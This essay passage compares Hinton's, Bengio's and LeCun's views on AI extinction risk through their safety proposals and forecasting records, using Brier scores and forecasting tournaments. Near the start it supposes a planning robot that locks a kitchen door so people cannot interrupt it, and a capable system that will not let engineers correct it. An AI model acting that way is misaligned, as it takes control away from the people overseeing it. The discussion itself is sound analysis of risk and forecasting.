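A better test would be to record AI researchers' views, wait several years, and compare those who had since studied safety research with those who hadn't. Even then, the comparison would be informative only if something other than worry, such as a new job, had prompted the reading.

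### What the three men have done themselves

Field's explanation doesn't fit LeCun, who knows the argument for instrumental convergence, though he may be wrong about it. He debated it on Facebook with Russell, Bengio and others in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. His position was roughly that only a carelessly designed machine would resist being switched off, and that engineers could add safeguards to its objective as problems appeared.

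He has also proposed a design that he thinks people could control. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper, he describes a system that predicts the results of its possible plans, gives each plan a cost and carries out the cheapest. Its builders would hard-wire some of the costs so that the system couldn't learn to ignore them. LeCun has since called such built-in limits guardrails. In simplified form:

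> cost of a plan = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking guardrails

Suppose a robot fetching coffee chooses the route with the lowest total penalty for delay and harm. A quick route that knocks over a child has a penalty of 0 + 100, and a slower route around the child has a penalty of 5 + 0, so the robot takes the slower route. A chatbot, by contrast, has learned from examples which answers to avoid, and people can sometimes get around that training with an unusual request.

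The guardrails work only against harms that the builders anticipated and the system can predict. If nobody has penalized locking the kitchen door, and a locked door stops people from interrupting the robot, the plan it rates best may include locking the door. Instrumental convergence therefore applies more clearly to the planning system LeCun wants than to today's chatbots. He would expect engineers to notice the locked door and add a guardrail. Hinton and Bengio fear that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't let engineers correct the mistake.

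Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building a system without goals. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero is developing it. It would work out theories that might explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would not act in the world. It could also block another AI system's proposed action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high. A sceptic could answer that companies will build agents anyway because they are useful, and that anyone could make a question-answering system act like an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Nobody has tried either man's design on a system more capable than people.

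Hinton co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article with Bengio but has no comparable research programme. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* recalls him telling an audience at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that he wanted to retire and didn't plan to do safety research. He said he did outreach because he thought it was the best way he could help and he liked seeing himself on television. The comment is a paraphrase from memory, but it fits his public role.

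Whether LeCun's proposal counts as safety research depends on the definition. Grace and colleagues defined it for their respondents as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. LeCun mainly aims to make a more capable machine, so his paper probably doesn't qualify. By that definition, Bengio is well ahead of both Hinton and LeCun. A looser definition that included LeCun's design would put him above Hinton. A novice who trusted whoever had done more safety research would side with Bengio against LeCun, but might side with LeCun against Hinton.

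Bengio's safety work also can't explain why he became worried, because he did most of it after he began warning people in 2023. Three years of studying the problem haven't reassured him, which is still some evidence that the risk is serious. At a guess, a researcher in his position might stay worried 95% of the time if the risk is serious and 80% of the time if it isn't, since people seldom withdraw public warnings. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, which would raise a novice's confidence that the risk is serious from 50% to 54%. LeCun has known the argument about instrumental convergence since at least 2019 and is still not worried, so a novice who gives Bengio credit for persistence should give LeCun some too.

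## Forecasting record as a credential

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have each held their opinions for years, which doesn't show who is right, but past forecasts might. Goldman thought track records could be a novice's best evidence. They have an advantage over prizes, posts and citation counts because they depend on events rather than on other researchers' admiration.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score "AI could become very disruptive", because almost anything that happens would fit it. A forecast needs a deadline, an outcome that both sides would recognise and, ideally, a probability. The usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

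> Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recalls in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, while the most overconfident went as high as 98%.

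| Stated chance of a Clinton win | Score after she lost | Score if she had won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Raising a forecast of a Clinton win from 70% to 98% would have improved a forecaster's score by 0.09 if she had won, but worsened it by 0.47 when she lost. Forecasters can also expect better scores when they report what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes in a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and about 0.29 by saying 98%.

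A forecaster's score on one question means little, since a person who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten. The average score over many questions reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and discrimination means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

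### Do credentials predict accuracy?

Tetlock spent almost twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s, testing how well experts predict political and economic events. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions for him (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided ten points among them, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience.

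The experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. When they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Experience, qualifications and access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy, and they were no more accurate on questions within their own specialism. This is a reason to doubt that insiders at AI companies must know best.

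Gardner and Tetlock put the predictive value of "Ph.Ds, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes" disconcertingly close to zero. The study is solid evidence about PhDs and professorships but weaker evidence about Nobel Prizes, since its 280 volunteers are unlikely to have included many laureates.

Style of thinking did make a difference. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called the worse forecasters hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere and often call things certain or impossible. The better ones were foxes, who draw on many sources and often say "maybe". When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs 19%.

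More famous experts made worse forecasts, according to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006). Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues". Tetlock attributes this to producers, who he says prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who expects little change. The three laureates became famous for building things that worked, so the finding may apply less to them than to television pundits, but it does apply to the choice of which of their remarks reach the public.

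The study may be too harsh on experts. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which helped the random guesser by ruling out absurd predictions such as growth of a million per cent. The experts also easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor. Expertise therefore helped up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock put at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

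The same pattern appeared in a very different setting. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope had thousands of online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes under different payments and forms of encouragement. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of these treatments, then compared the forecasts with the results.

The experts' academic rank, field, citations and experience with similar settings did not correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts. As a group, experts beat non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the treatments. The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts, so a novice would have done better to average all the forecasts than to rely on the most cited experts.

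All 208 forecasters had already passed the usual academic hurdles, and a trait that everyone has to some degree is a poor way to tell people apart. But Hinton and LeCun have passed those hurdles too, so the same problem applies to them. The larger difference from forecasting AI risk is the task, since key-pressing takes ten minutes and the forecasts didn't depend on machines that don't exist. If citations don't help people predict key-pressing, it would be surprising if they helped people predict AI catastrophe.

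How a person forecasts is the main predictor of accuracy. From 2011 the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded much larger forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 world events over two years. Skill was fairly stable over time. The better forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they revised their forecasts more often. The most accurate became known as superforecasters, but they earned that title on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so.

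### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked superforecasters about extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and earned money for persuading each other.

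| Median forecast for 2100, all causes | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differed most over AI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, those figures come to about 0.05% and 0.4% per decade. Even the experts' figure was far below Hinton's 10% in ten years, and the superforecasters' was close to LeCun's. But the forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT came out, when Hinton still thought the danger was decades away.

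The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, the movement LeCun suspects of having an agenda, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The answer format also affects people's estimates of small probabilities. In a related survey, members of the public who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave a probability of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought that the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this because they had considered views or practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test it. A novice shouldn't read much into the difference between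 0.38% and 0.1%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants have suggested ordinary reasons for this, including slow replies in the comment threads, hastily written notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. Still, if people who spent four months on the subject couldn't agree about whose arguments were better, a novice can't expect to settle it from a few interviews.

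### When the first answers came in

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 short-term questions out of the tournament's 172. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group beat a forecast of no change or a continuation of the current trend, which resembles Tetlock's result from decades earlier. The median of everyone's forecasts again beat most individuals.

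On AI, both groups expected too little. The Institute looked at how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

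The experts gave these four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four surprises have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the ratios can't be multiplied as if the questions were independent. Doing that would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but two or three to one is a more reasonable reading. This evidence concerns how fast AI improves and doesn't show what a superhuman system would do.

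On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Direct air capture removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Nobody knows whether it will also make them more accurate about an AI takeover.

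The Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone's score on the 38 questions therefore gives a novice almost no reason to favour or discount their opinion on extinction.

This null result doesn't rule out a small connection, because the participants were all fairly skilled and 38 questions leave a lot to luck. But there is a reason to expect little connection. Those most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators while disagreeing sharply about extinction, so the answers to such questions can't do much to separate the two groups. Better evidence may arrive in 2030, when the next set of questions comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick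 Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The 2026 panel

The Institute now also runs a panel that regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early, and concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

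A reader's comment on the post gives a reason to soften that a little. The relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so by that count GPT-5.2 added two to what AI could already do. Even so, the miss is in the same direction as on the tournament's four AI questions, which is harder to explain by a small sample.

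In the eighth round, in spring 2026, the panel considered artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047.

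At face value, the 2050 forecast fits LeCun's view better than that of Hinton, who in September thought the danger might be ten years away or less. Given the panel's record, the true date is probably earlier, but a novice can't say how much earlier, because a five-year error on a programming test doesn't convert into a number of years on a question this broad.

AI systems may soon have forecasting records of their own. In February 2026 the Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report differs greatly from the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI beats them.

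### What the three men predicted

None of the three laureates took part in a public tournament, so their records consist of remarks in interviews, talks and articles. They seldom attached a probability. The better-known dated ones include:

| Date | Who | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | Hinton | Computers will have common sense within a decade | Arguable |
| May 2015 | All three, in their Nature review | Learning from unlabelled data will become far more important, and attention will improve language systems | Right |
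| Autumn 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | Wrong at five years, and disputable at ten |
| December 2016 | LeCun | Most of what intelligent machines learn will come from unlabelled data | Broadly right so far |
| January 2022 | LeCun | No model trained on text alone will learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Wrong |
| Mid-2023 | Hinton and Bengio | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
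| October 2024 | LeCun | Human-level AI will take several years, if not a decade | Open |
| January 2025 | LeCun | Within five years nobody will build AI systems around today's kind of language model | Open until 2030 |
| September 2026 | LeCun | No intelligence superior to ours in the next three years | Open until 2029 |
| November 2026 | Hinton | An AI "Chernobyl" this year or next | Open until the end of 2027 |

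Hinton's critics most often quote his remark about radiologists. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when he spoke, and used AI to help them. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

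LeCun made his worst prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that if you push a table, anything on it moves too, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. LeCun could reply that answering a question about a table isn't the same as understanding tables, and he still says that language models don't understand the physical world. But his original claim was about what they would learn, and a novice can only score what a person said.

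If "completely obvious" means 95% and "never" means 99%, the Brier scores are 0.90 for Hinton's five-year claim and 0.98 for LeCun's. Both are terrible, and the difference between them comes from guessing which probabilities the words meant. Hinton overestimated how fast AI would take over a job, while LeCun underestimated what a particular method could learn. An AI forecaster could learn from both mistakes without deciding which man is the better forecaster.

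Hinton's defence resembles those Tetlock heard from his experts. They often said that a failed prediction had been a near miss, that the questions should have run for longer, or that they had "made the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Anyone whose warning about AI doesn't come true can use that last excuse, and it is sometimes a good one, since a 10% risk would justify a warning even if nothing happened. But a warning that can be excused this way can't by itself give the person who made it a good forecasting record.

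Bengio doubts that anyone can predict AI's course, and he has made fewer forecasts that can be scored. His range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI is wide enough to fit most outcomes. Hinton gave the same range within weeks of him but said he had little confidence in it. LeCun's estimate of "several years, if not a decade" falls mostly inside that range. The arrival of human-level AI in 2033 would fit all three forecasts.

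The forecasts in their joint review in Nature also held up well. Language models today learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text, and they depend on attention, although the review expected attention to improve an older kind of network. Because the three wrote the review together, it doesn't help a novice choose between them, and neither does the Turing Award.

This table can support a case for either man. An admirer of Hinton could accurately cite common sense and LeCun's prediction about the table, while an admirer of LeCun could just as accurately cite the radiologists and LeCun's early emphasis on unlabelled data. Suppose each man had made 40 checkable predictions and got 30 right. An opponent could list only the ten failures, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other 30. Our table has the same weakness, because people remember and repeat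 striking predictions, especially those that failed.

A fair comparison would set the rule for choosing predictions in advance, for instance by including every dated prediction about AI that each man made between 2012 and 2022. Judges who didn't know who had made each prediction would then decide whether it came true. The missing probabilities would still be a problem, and the tournament's near-zero correlations suggest that a novice might learn little about extinction from the result.

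### How slowly the main question yields evidence

Tetlock himself helped explain why extinction is a poor subject for forecasting tournaments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain with extreme stakes, "slow accuracy feedback" and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Evidence from such forecasts accumulates slowly. If Hinton's figure for the next decade is 10% and LeCun's is again an illustrative 0.1%, a decade without catastrophe favours LeCun by only 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. LeCun would have a much better Brier score, 0.000001 against Hinton's 0.01, even though Hinton would also have expected no catastrophe.

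If both men's figures applied to every later decade too, which neither has claimed, a novice who started at even odds would move like this:

| Time without a catastrophe | Odds in LeCun's favour | Confidence in LeCun's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 1.11 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 years | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 100 years | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| 220 years | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |

A catastrophe would favour Hinton by 0.1 / 0.001, or 100 to 1.

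To get around the delay in checking long-range forecasts, the Institute also paid tournament participants for predicting each other's answers, in case this skill turned out to be an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Those who did it best gave lower estimates of every risk, which is mildly encouraging for LeCun's side. But a person can be good at predicting what a crowd thinks even when the crowd is wrong, and it will take decades to learn whether this skill goes with accuracy about 2050 or 2100.

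Smaller disasters would yield evidence sooner, and Hinton's "Chernobyl" is a fairly specific example, either a worldwide blackout or a week-long collapse of the global payment system, according to the Hungarian news site 444. LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po that widespread cyberattacks by an AI that surpasses people were unrealistic in the short term, according to Alliancy. The two claims don't directly conflict, since a system could black out a continent without surpassing people in general.

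But suppose Hinton and LeCun agreed on a wording, and Hinton gave such an event a 60% chance by the end of 2027 while LeCun gave it 5%. If it happened, the evidence would favour Hinton's forecast by 12 to 1. If it didn't, the evidence would favour LeCun's by 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, which is more than LeCun would gain from eighty years without an extinction. I invented these percentages because neither man has published any for this kind of event.
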